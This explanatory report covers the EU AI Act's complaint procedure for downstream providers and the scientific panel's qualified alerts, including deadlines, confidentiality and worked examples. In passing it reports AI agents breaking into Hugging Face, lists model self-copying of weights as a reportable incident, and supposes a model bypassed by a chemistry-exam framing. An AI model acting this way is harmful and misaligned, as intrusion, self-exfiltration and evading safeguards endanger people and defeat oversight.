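# Complaints by downstream providers and alerts by the scientific panel under the EU AI Act

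## What model providers must report themselves

Downstream complaints and qualified alerts are two procedures in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act that let people outside an AI company warn the regulator about that company's model. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and entered into force in August 2024. For the most capable models, it relies mainly on the developers, who must notify the regulator of their models, explain why they consider the risks acceptable and report serious incidents. The two procedures supplement this reporting, so what they can add depends on what developers must already report. Businesses that build products on an AI model, usually somebody else's, can submit downstream complaints, and a panel of independent experts can issue qualified alerts.

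### Models, products and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The model is the trained core that turns a question into an answer. The system is the finished product around it, with a user interface, a set of instructions and perhaps a connection to a database. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and companies can integrate it into many kinds of product. A company is a model provider if it develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the company offers the model for free or is based outside the EU, according to the opening articles in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

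Suppose a small software firm in Porto sells dental practices an assistant that answers patients' messages and books appointments. The firm wrote the interface, the calendar link and the instructions, but it rents the language model from a large AI company and accesses it over the internet. The AI company is the model provider, the Porto firm is a downstream provider, and the dental practices that use the assistant are "deployers". If the assistant starts to invent appointment times after the AI company updates its model, the practices will call the Porto firm, and the AI company may hear of the problem late or never.

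The legal definition of a downstream provider is wider than this example. Article 3(68), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, covers any provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under a contract. An AI company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore also qualifies, but in practice the right to complain is useful mainly to firms like the one in Porto.

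The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the model providers. It has no separate legal personality, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office is fairly small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Office must inform the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, before it acts on an alert from the scientific panel.

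### Which models carry the reporting duties

All model providers must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Only providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the AI Office and report incidents to it. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market or matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models.

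A model can enter this class in two ways under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Commission may also decide, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, so that models the operation count misses can still be included. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which it says include the model's evaluation results, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

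It is not settled how many companies these duties will cover. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models will be above the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission must amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. If a model is below the threshold and the Commission has made no decision about it, the AI Office receives no notification or routine incident reports from its provider.

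### Notification of a new model

The provider's first report is a notification to the Commission. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 52*, it is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model has high-impact capabilities or the provider knows that it will have them. The provider can usually know this before training ends, because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. For example, ten thousand chips, each carrying out 400 trillion useful operations a second, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days. A provider that has booked those chips for two months therefore knows on the first day of training that the model will pass 10^25.

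When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model meets the condition but exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported if it learns of the model in some other way. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

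### Reports under the Code of Practice

Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days and no form for a report. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that providers can use to show compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A provider that does not adhere to the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

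Signatories write two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. The company must finalize it within four weeks of the Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before the model's release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The second is the Model Report, the fullest account the AI Office gets. In it, the provider must describe the model and how it is intended to behave, justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider also includes the results of all relevant evaluations with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, any reports by outside evaluators, and a general description of how it plans to develop the model over the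 next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

A provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately submits an interim report with the core justification. The provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a near miss. Even without such grounds, it must send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

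### Serious incidents and their deadlines

A serious incident, in Article 3(49) of the Act, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sorts the first reports by the type of harm:

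| What the model's involvement led to | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights, and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

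The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code allows late reports only "in exceptional circumstances".

The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the provider has done or recommends. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

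The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, but the Act's definition of a serious incident covers a cyberattack only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Companies that have not signed the Code are bound only by this narrower definition and the requirement to report "without undue delay". The scope of the definition is itself debatable. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that providers had to report the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

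The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, also requires providers of high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises to send serious incident reports to the Office instead of to national authorities. The Office supervises some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, for example. The rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027 at the earliest, so the Office will receive few of these reports before then.

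### Why a regulator might want other sources

No deadline starts for an incident that the provider does not know about. The AI company in the example above sees the requests from Porto and the answers sent back, but not the dental practice or the patient who turned up on the wrong day. A company that has published a model for download may not even see the requests. The Code acknowledges in a recital that information about what could lead up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of the event. Signatories therefore promise to look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents to the company or the AI Office.

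A provider can also misread facts it already has. Wrong answers in one customer's product look like the result of that customer's bad instructions until several customers compare their results, which competitors seldom do. Signatories themselves define the risk tiers against which they measure their models, and decide whether later events have undermined the justification in the Model Report. A provider acting in good faith may therefore fail to record a danger that fits none of its tiers.

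Providers also have an incentive to hold things back. A frank report can lead to questions, an order to restrict or withdraw the model, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also damage the provider's reputation and lose it customers. The same recital of the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which suggests that some providers may fear it would be treated as one. This incentive doesn't prove that providers withhold information, and the random samples, the outside evaluators' reports, and fines for incorrect or misleading information provide some checks. But the provider chooses most of its outside evaluators, though it has to explain the choice.

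Only the provider has the training records, the internal test results and the versions of a model without safeguards, and no customer's complaint can replace them. Outsiders do not generally know more than the provider, but they may notice effects that the provider does not hear about or has interpreted too favourably.

### When the rules apply

The duties of model providers, including notification and incident reports, have applied since 2 August 2025. During the first year, the AI Office could request information but not compel it. The European Commission says that it received information from providers that year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Its powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, as did Articles 89 and 90, the legal bases for complaints by downstream providers and alerts by the scientific panel. On 24 August,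 the Office sent model providers its first formal information requests, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Providers of general-purpose AI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the Code named as the most advanced at the time. A firm whose product still runs on one of them will find it hard to allege a breach of these duties before the 2027 deadline.

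The Digital Omnibus did not change any of these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the powers began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56 or between Articles 77 and 95, so Articles 51 to 55, 89 and 90 remain as they were in 2024. The deadline for older models is also unchanged.

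A downstream complaint is a reasoned allegation that a model provider has infringed the Act. Downstream providers have had the right to lodge one since August 2026, and the AI Office keeps a dedicated channel for these complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A qualified alert is a reasoned warning to the AI Office from the scientific panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 90*, the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.

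## What the legal texts provide for complaints by downstream providers

Article 89(2) of the Act gives downstream providers "the right to lodge a complaint alleging an infringement of this Regulation". The complaint must be "duly reasoned" and include at least the model provider's point of contact, a description of the facts, the provisions of the Act concerned and the downstream provider's reasons for believing the model provider infringed them. It must also include any other information the downstream provider considers relevant, including, where appropriate, what it has gathered "on its own initiative" (Future of Life Institute's copy of the Article). A downstream provider can therefore send the results of its own tests as well as what the model provider told it.

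The point of contact is easy to find for at least some companies. Google, for example, has a web page called *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where downstream providers, national authorities and the AI Office can ask about its model documentation. Naming the right provisions takes more work, and a small firm may need a lawyer to do it.

The firm need not have suffered a loss or raised the matter with the model provider first. The Article sets no deadline, but if a firm waits too long, the Commission may no longer be able to impose a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for fining model providers, gives the Commission five years from the infringing conduct, or from the day it stopped. Investigative steps such as an information request restart this period, but the total is normally limited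 to ten years.

The wording does not require a complainant to use the model it complains about. A firm that builds on one company's model could apparently complain about another company's model, perhaps one it tested and rejected. It would then not have to accuse its own supplier, though it would usually know less about that model.

### Which infringements the Commission accepts

"This Regulation" in Article 89(2) means the whole Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a web page of 31 July that explains how to complain, covers only infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Article 53 contains the documentation, copyright and training-summary duties of all model providers. Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 55 contains the extra duties for systemic-risk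 models.

Some narrowing of what complaints can cover is easy to defend. The European Commission's *Recital 162*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the complaints as concerning "the rules on providers of general-purpose AI models and systems". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose models. It could therefore do little with a complaint about, for example, a national authority's rules for recruitment software.

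The reason the channel leaves out Article 52 is less clear. That article is also in Chapter V and requires providers to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification first among the duties for these models. According to an analysis by the Future of Life Institute, it is highly plausible that the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 52. If so, a model provider can be fined for an infringement that its customers cannot complain about through the channel.

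A model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model even if its provider has not disclosed them, so a firm that suspects concealment can still allege that the provider has neglected its Article 55 duties. The allegation would be hard to support, because without the training records the firm would have to rely on outside estimates of the computing power used in training or on the model's test results.

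The complaint channel also doesn't cover the duties to answer information requests correctly (Article 91) and to give the Commission access for evaluations (Article 92). This omission matters little, because a customer rarely knows what its supplier has told the Commission. A customer that does know could still allege a breach of the general duty to cooperate with the Commission, which the channel covers because it is in paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 53*.

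The omission of Article 25(4) may matter more to makers of high-risk products. The Digital Omnibus reworded this provision to expressly cover companies that supply an AI model for a high-risk system. Supplier and customer must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and a supplier that infringes the rule can now be fined. For a firm that sells recruitment software, a supplier's refusal to sign such an agreement could be the main grievance. The firm would have to complain to a national authority, and could do so only once the high-risk rules apply.

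Because a web page cannot amend the Act, a firm could still send the AI Office a reasoned complaint about Article 52 and rely directly on Article 89(2). The EU courts might eventually have to decide whether the Office could reject such a complaint as ineligible. Most complaints will not raise this question, since nearly all of a model provider's obligations to its customers under Chapter V are in Article 53.

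### Who can complain

Only the provider of an AI system with a model built into it can complain. The provider can be a company or a public body, and it does not have to sell the system. Putting the system into service under its own name is enough. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff on a rented model should qualify, and a university that releases a free app probably should too. A researcher who only tests the model through its public interface does not qualify.

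It is less clear whether a firm that is still choosing a model can complain. Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give documentation to firms that "intend to integrate" the model, but the Act defines a downstream provider as one that "integrates" a model. A start-up that asks for the documentation, never receives it and therefore builds nothing was entitled to the documents, but it may be unable to complain unless it already sells another AI product.

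An AI company whose chatbot runs on its own model is also a downstream provider, so Article 89(2) would seem to let it complain about a rival. The AI Office may disagree. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, a page about a more general procedure, describes the downstream channel as one for systems that contain a model "from another provider". The Act's definition should prevail over that description. Such a company has the staff to test a rival's model thoroughly and does not depend on the rival to supply its own, although the AI Office would have to allow for its commercial motive.

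Many firms fine-tune a rented or downloaded model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines says that these firms do not automatically take on all the duties of a model provider. Under the guidelines, they usually become one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, or about a month on ten thousand chips. Few customers will come near this threshold. Those that exceed it remain downstream providers and can still complain about the original developer, but they also have duties of their own, and a complaint would draw the AI Office's attention to them. Even below the threshold, the developer can argue that the fine-tuning caused the problem.

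Users, researchers and injured people need a different route. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national body that supervises AI products. The AI Office runs its own Article 85 complaint tool for the systems it supervises directly. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers and public interest organisations among those who can use the tool. But the tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so a patient who suspects a model provider of hiding an incident cannot report it there.

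The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person might complain about a model to a national authority, which can then ask the Commission to use its powers against the model provider. This relies on Article 85 not being expressly limited to infringements by the makers of AI systems, and the Institute acknowledges that the reading is unconfirmed. However, the word "relevant" in Article 85 may restrict each authority to complaints about the systems it supervises. A patient may do better to tell the firm that made the product, since that firm can itself complain to the AI Office.

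### Submitting a complaint

The firm downloads the Commission's form, completes the mandatory fields, signs it and emails it. The European Commission says that the firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and that a supply contract and a link to the product should normally be enough to show this. The firm must also give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission encourages supporting documents where available but does not require them. The firm can write in any official EU language.

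The implementing regulation requires documents sent to the Commission electronically to carry a "qualified electronic signature", one backed by a certificate from an approved provider. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received, though it must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem. It is unclear whether the requirement applies to a complaint that arrives before any proceedings exist, but a cautious firm would use such a signature anyway.

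Each complaint receives a reference number, which the complainant quotes in later correspondence. The AI Office tells the complainant if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. It promises confidential handling but does not accept anonymous complaints. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that examined the channel's privacy statement, reports that the Commission will not process a form without the mandatory details and keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file. The Commission may also pass information to other EU institutions, national authorities and outside experts.

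Only the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* offers anonymity, with a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask follow-up questions. The tool is for individuals with a professional connection to an AI company, such as its employees, so a customer firm cannot use it to complain anonymously.

### The complainant's right to a hearing

Article 6(1) of the European Commission's implementing regulation gives complainants the right to express their views before the Commission closes a case. The right applies when the Commission has opened fining proceedings after a downstream provider's complaint and then finds no grounds for a fine.

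This right arises late in the process, and many complainants may never be able to use it. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. If it questions the provider, is satisfied with the answers and stops there, it has no proceedings to close and so does not have to hear the complainant. It can also choose not to investigate at all.

The regulation gives the complainant no right to see the file or the accused provider's defence, so the complainant may have to comment on a plan to close the case without knowing what the provider said. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, but the regulation sets no minimum period for the complainant. Complainants in EU competition cases have stronger rights.

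A hearing can still affect the outcome, because a complainant who knows how the model behaves in its product can point out facts that do not fit a finding of no infringement. The Commission can later reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and a complainant's written objections would make that easier to show. Only complainants under Article 89(2) have this right to be heard, so a user who persuades a national authority to contact the Commission does not get it.

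### Business secrets and the complainant's name

A company that faces a fine is entitled to know the evidence against it, which limits the confidentiality the Commission can offer. The accused provider can ask for access to the file only after the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings. It then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.

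Unlike the provider itself, a limited number of its external lawyers, economists and technical experts can read all the documents on the file without redactions. The Commission receives their names in advance. They must not be employed by the provider or pass anything on to it. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, but only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to the firm that supplied it outweighs its importance for the defence.

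Under Article 9(2), anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees to this access. A complainant that sends its system instructions, customer list or private test questions should therefore expect the accused provider's outside experts to read them. It can try to keep them from the provider's own staff, but the Commission may ask it to mark each secret, justify each claim, and supply a redacted copy with a short description of every omission. If the complainant does not do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides that something can be disclosed, the complainant has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure anyway, but no sooner than a week after it notifies the complainant of that decision.

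The regulation has no special rule for the complainant's name. The complainant could argue that its name is "other confidential information" because the provider might retaliate, and the Commission could then redact it. The provider may still be able to identify the complainant, because it can search its logs for the answers quoted in the complaint, and few of its customers make an appointment assistant for Portuguese dentists. Even the Commission's first questions to the provider may be specific enough to reveal who complained.

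PPC Land is right to warn that a complaint goes into a file "readable by the party complained against", but access is narrower than that phrase suggests. A provider sees the file only if it receives preliminary findings, and its employees do not get the unredacted version. The provider may use the documents only for the case and related legal proceedings, so it could not lawfully use them to decide which customer to cut off. However, a customer that was cut off would find such misuse hard to prove, and fear of this may deter some firms from complaining.

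### An example: a suspected unreported incident

Suppose the Porto firm's dental assistant runs on a systemic-risk model released in March 2026, and the model's provider has signed the Code of Practice. The provider updates the model on 5 October. Four days later, a patient writes that she has a swollen jaw and a fever after an extraction. The assistant replies that this is normal and offers her an appointment the following week. On 11 October she goes into intensive care with an infection that has spread to her neck.

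The dental practice tells the firm on 14 October. The firm keeps its own instructions unchanged and runs the same message 100 times on each version of the model. The old version advises emergency care 97 times and the new one 58 times. The firm sends these results to the provider's incident address on 15 October and receives an acknowledgement. By 20 November, nobody has asked for the firm's logs, and the provider has declined to say whether it has informed the AI Office.

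The firm should allege a breach of Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay and, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, to keep track of and document them. Signatories to the Code have 15 days to report serious harm to health, which here means until 30 October. The Code is voluntary, so missing its deadline is not automatically a breach of the Act, but the firm can use that date to argue that any later report was unduly late.

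| What the firm must argue | Its evidence | How the argument may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries systemic risk | The Commission's public list and the model name on its invoices | The firm may be renting a smaller model that is not on the list |
| A serious incident happened | The practice's account and, with the patient's consent, her hospital records | The provider may dispute how serious the harm was, or that the delay caused it |
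| The model was involved | The conversation log and the 200 test runs | The provider may blame the firm's instructions |
| The provider knew | The email of 15 October and the acknowledgement | The provider may say that no one had yet read the email |
| The provider did not report | Its silence, and the fact that it never asked for the logs | It may have reported without telling the firm |

The firm can't prove the last point, because incident reports go to the AI Office and not to customers. But the Office can check its own records if the complaint gives enough detail to identify the event, such as the date, the model version and the harm. If the Office finds no report, its absence and the firm's evidence that the provider knew about the event together make a serious case, though neither would be enough alone. If it finds one, this part of the complaint fails, although the test runs may show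 that the report was incomplete. The firm might never learn whether the Office found a report, since the Office must protect the provider's confidential information.

Point (b) of Article 55 refers to systemic risks, but point (c) covers "serious incidents" without that restriction. This wording counts against another argument the provider could make, that the Article is about systemic risks and one patient's infection is not such a risk. A better objection is that the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, and the system here belongs to the Porto firm. But if this released the model provider from its duty, point (c) would have little effect on models that mostly reach the public through other companies' products.

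The firm would be wise to add a second allegation, under Article 53(1)(b). This article requires the provider to keep its documentation for customers up to date, so that they have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII sets out the minimum content. If the latest version predates the update and mentions no change in medical answers, the firm can show this from papers it already has. The provider may reply that it need not document every change in behaviour. This breach is less serious than a concealed incident, but the firm can argue it without knowing what the AI Office has received.

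Complaining also has risks for the firm. The complaint records that its product gave a patient dangerous advice, which could matter if she sues. Her messages are health data, and under the channel's privacy statement, complainants should leave out personal data about others unless it is strictly necessary, so the firm should remove her name. If the assistant counts as a high-risk system, the firm will in future have to report such incidents to a national authority itself. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains this duty.

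### Dangers that break no rule

The firm in this example can complain because the provider apparently did not do something the Act required. Suppose instead that no patient was harmed, but the firm found during testing that the model would explain how to make a poisonous gas if the user phrased the question as a chemistry exam. The AI Office might well want to know about this danger, but Article 89(2) requires the firm to name the provision that the provider infringed, and without a serious incident the provider had nothing to report under Article 55(1)(c).

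The firm could try to base its complaint on Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty is broad enough to cover many dangers, but the firm would have to explain why the provider's assessment or safeguards were inadequate without having seen the Model Report. The provider may have found the same weakness, judged the remaining risk acceptable and told the AI Office so. In that case, the provider could be complying with the Act even though the model is dangerous in this respect.

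Article 55 does not apply to models outside the systemic-risk class, and Article 53 does not require their providers to make them safe. If such a model is open-source, its provider does not have to supply documentation either. A firm that discovers a dangerous ability in one of these models can write to the AI Office, which may investigate possible infringements on its own initiative. But unless the firm can also identify a breach, its letter is not a downstream complaint and the firm has no right to a hearing.

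## What the legal texts provide for alerts by the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a systemic-risk model. It can do so even if the provider has complied with the Act, whereas a firm that finds a dangerous ability in a model can complain only if it can also identify a breach.

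### Alerts about a risk

The Act does not define a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". "Concrete" probably excludes a general worry that models are becoming too capable, so the panel would have to name a model and explain how it could cause harm. "Union level" suggests harm that could spread well beyond one product or one country. If the model behind the Porto firm's assistant also answered the chemistry-exam question about poisonous gas in every other product that runs on it, the panel could reasonably call this a risk at Union level. The case would be much weaker if the fault appeared only with the Porto firm's own instructions.

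It is less clear whether the panel can issue such an alert about a model outside the systemic-risk class. Article 90(1) refers simply to "a general-purpose AI model". But the Article's title mentions systemic risks, and in the European Commission's text an alert must give the point of contact for the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned". *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also refers to "possible systemic risks at Union level" in its list of the panel's tasks. Because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, the provider of a smaller model could argue that its model cannot pose such a risk.

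The wording about the point of contact only weakly supports that argument. It applies to every alert, including one meant to get the AI Office to recognise a systemic-risk model that is missing from the Commission's list, so it cannot limit alerts to models on the list. A panel worried about a smaller model can also reduce the legal uncertainty by arguing that the model's impact is large enough for it to count as a systemic-risk model.

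### Alerts about a model's classification

Alerts about classification are meant to help the AI Office find systemic-risk models it does not know about. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* mentions them together with the Commission's power to designate a model that its provider failed to notify. The AI Office's channel for downstream complaints does not cover the duty to notify, so an alert is the main formal way for outsiders to report such a failure.

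The panel can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from public facts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Suppose a company releases a model with 200 billion parameters for download but does not disclose how much training data it used. The model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations if the company trained it on more than about 8.3 trillion tokens. If similar models used between 8 and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate runs from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, mostly above the threshold.

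This estimate would give the panel reason to suspect that the model belongs in the class, though it would not prove it. The Act does not define "reason to suspect". The phrase must mean less than proof, since an alert is meant to let the Commission use its powers to find out more, but more than a hunch, since the alert has to be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts. In this example, the company's training records would settle the question, and the Commission can demand them.

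The panel can also issue an alert about a model below the threshold, because the Commission can decide to add it to the class. The criteria for this decision also include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can argue that a model belongs in the class before the Commission has decided. Article 51 refers to decisions "following a qualified alert", and the European Commission's *Recital 163* describes this ground as covering models that meet "the criteria that would lead to a classification". Both passages count against a strict reading of Article 51(1)(b), in which a model meets the condition only once the Commission has decided and the panel therefore has nothing to suspect beforehand.

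The panel does not accuse the provider of wrongdoing in any of these cases. An alert can be correct even if the provider complied with the Act, whereas a downstream complaint would then fail. The facts behind an alert may also point to an infringement, however. The company in the example should have notified the Commission if it knew that its model had passed the threshold.

### The members and their votes

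The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the rules for the panel, including the procedure for alerts. The panel can have at most 60 members, and the Commission appointed 60 on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission's list has 49 members who meet this condition, one more than the minimum. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is among the other 11.

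Most members work at universities. Their expertise includes testing models, cyberattacks and measuring training compute. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. He and two other members belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. Others work for non-profit organisations. Mantas Mazeika, for example, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in the United States, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

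Panel members may start preparing an alert "at any time" on their own initiative, without a request or permission from the AI Office. To issue it, they need a simple majority of all panel members, not just of those who vote. With 60 members, that is 31 votes. The reason given in the regulation for this requirement is the possible consequences of an alert for the provider.

The panel's rules of procedure could make the majority much easier to reach. The regulation says that they must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless enough people object by a deadline. If the panel could use this procedure for alerts, members who did not respond would help an alert pass, whereas otherwise they have the same effect as members who vote against.

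Conflicts of interest could also make an alert harder to pass. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission may require a member with a conflict to abstain from certain votes. The regulation does not exclude such members from the total used to calculate the majority. If ten of 60 members had to abstain, an alert would still seem to need 31 votes, or 62% of the 50 members able to vote. Conflicts are most likely in cases about the largest companies, so alerts about those companies could be the hardest to pass.

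A group that cannot get 31 votes can still write to the AI Office informally, but the Office would not have to process the letter within the deadline for alerts.

### Hearings with outsiders

The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence for an alert. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. The regulation calls these "thematic hearings with stakeholders", and the stakeholders could include downstream providers. Several firms that build on the same model could then tell the panel about a fault that each had taken for a mistake in its own product.

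But the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a firm that is afraid of its supplier may not want to appear. A hearing on a narrow enough topic would also warn the provider that the panel was considering an alert, and the provider might fix the fault before the panel had finished documenting it. That would be good for users, but it would leave the AI Office with less evidence of what had gone wrong.

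A firm can write to a panel member privately, but the regulation provides no channel for such messages, and the panel doesn't have to answer them.

### An example: an alert from first test to decision

Suppose three members find the weakness with the chemistry question on 11 January 2027. They repeat the test in several products and languages, then write an alert. The regulation sets no deadline for preparing an alert or voting on it, so the dates before 9 February in this example are assumptions.

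| Date in 2027 | What happens | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Three members decide to prepare an alert | Members may do this at any time |
| 1 February | They send a draft to the whole panel | No deadline |
| 8 February | 33 members vote for it, 8 vote against and 19 do not vote | At least 31 votes in favour |
| 9 February | The panel sends the alert through the AI Office's secure interface | It must contain the facts, the reasons and the provider's point of contact |
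| 19 February | The AI Office asks for the full test records | The alert no longer counts as complete |
| 5 March | The panel supplies the records | The two weeks run from this date |
| 19 March | Last day for the AI Office to process the alert | Two weeks from receipt of the complete alert |

Without the request for more records, the AI Office would have had to process the alert by 23 February. The request extended the deadline by 24 days, although the panel took only 14 days to answer. The later the Office asks, the more time it gains, because it has a full two weeks once the alert is complete again. It may ask "at any time" before its decision, and the regulation does not limit how often. The panel can partly guard against such delays by attaching its test records from the start.

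The rule on additional information refers to "the requesting member" of the panel and to substantiating "the request", although an alert comes from the whole panel. This appears to be a drafting error, copied from the article on requests for provider documents. The members who prepared the alert will presumably provide the information on the panel's behalf.

The AI Office then decides whether to use its investigative powers or close the alert. If it uses them, the secretariat appoints one member as rapporteur (the person who leads a task) and two as contributors to advise the Commission. If it closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons, although it must do so when it refuses to ask a provider for documents on the panel's behalf. The panel may therefore be unable to tell whether the Office doubted the evidence, already knew about the risk or lacked the staff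 to investigate.

### How the panel can obtain a provider's documents

An alert may include information that the panel gathered "on its own initiative". Members can test a model through its public interface, run an open model on their own computers, and study what the provider has published. The regulation provides for reimbursing their travel but contains no provision on the cost of tests, so members may have to rely on their employers' equipment and accounts.

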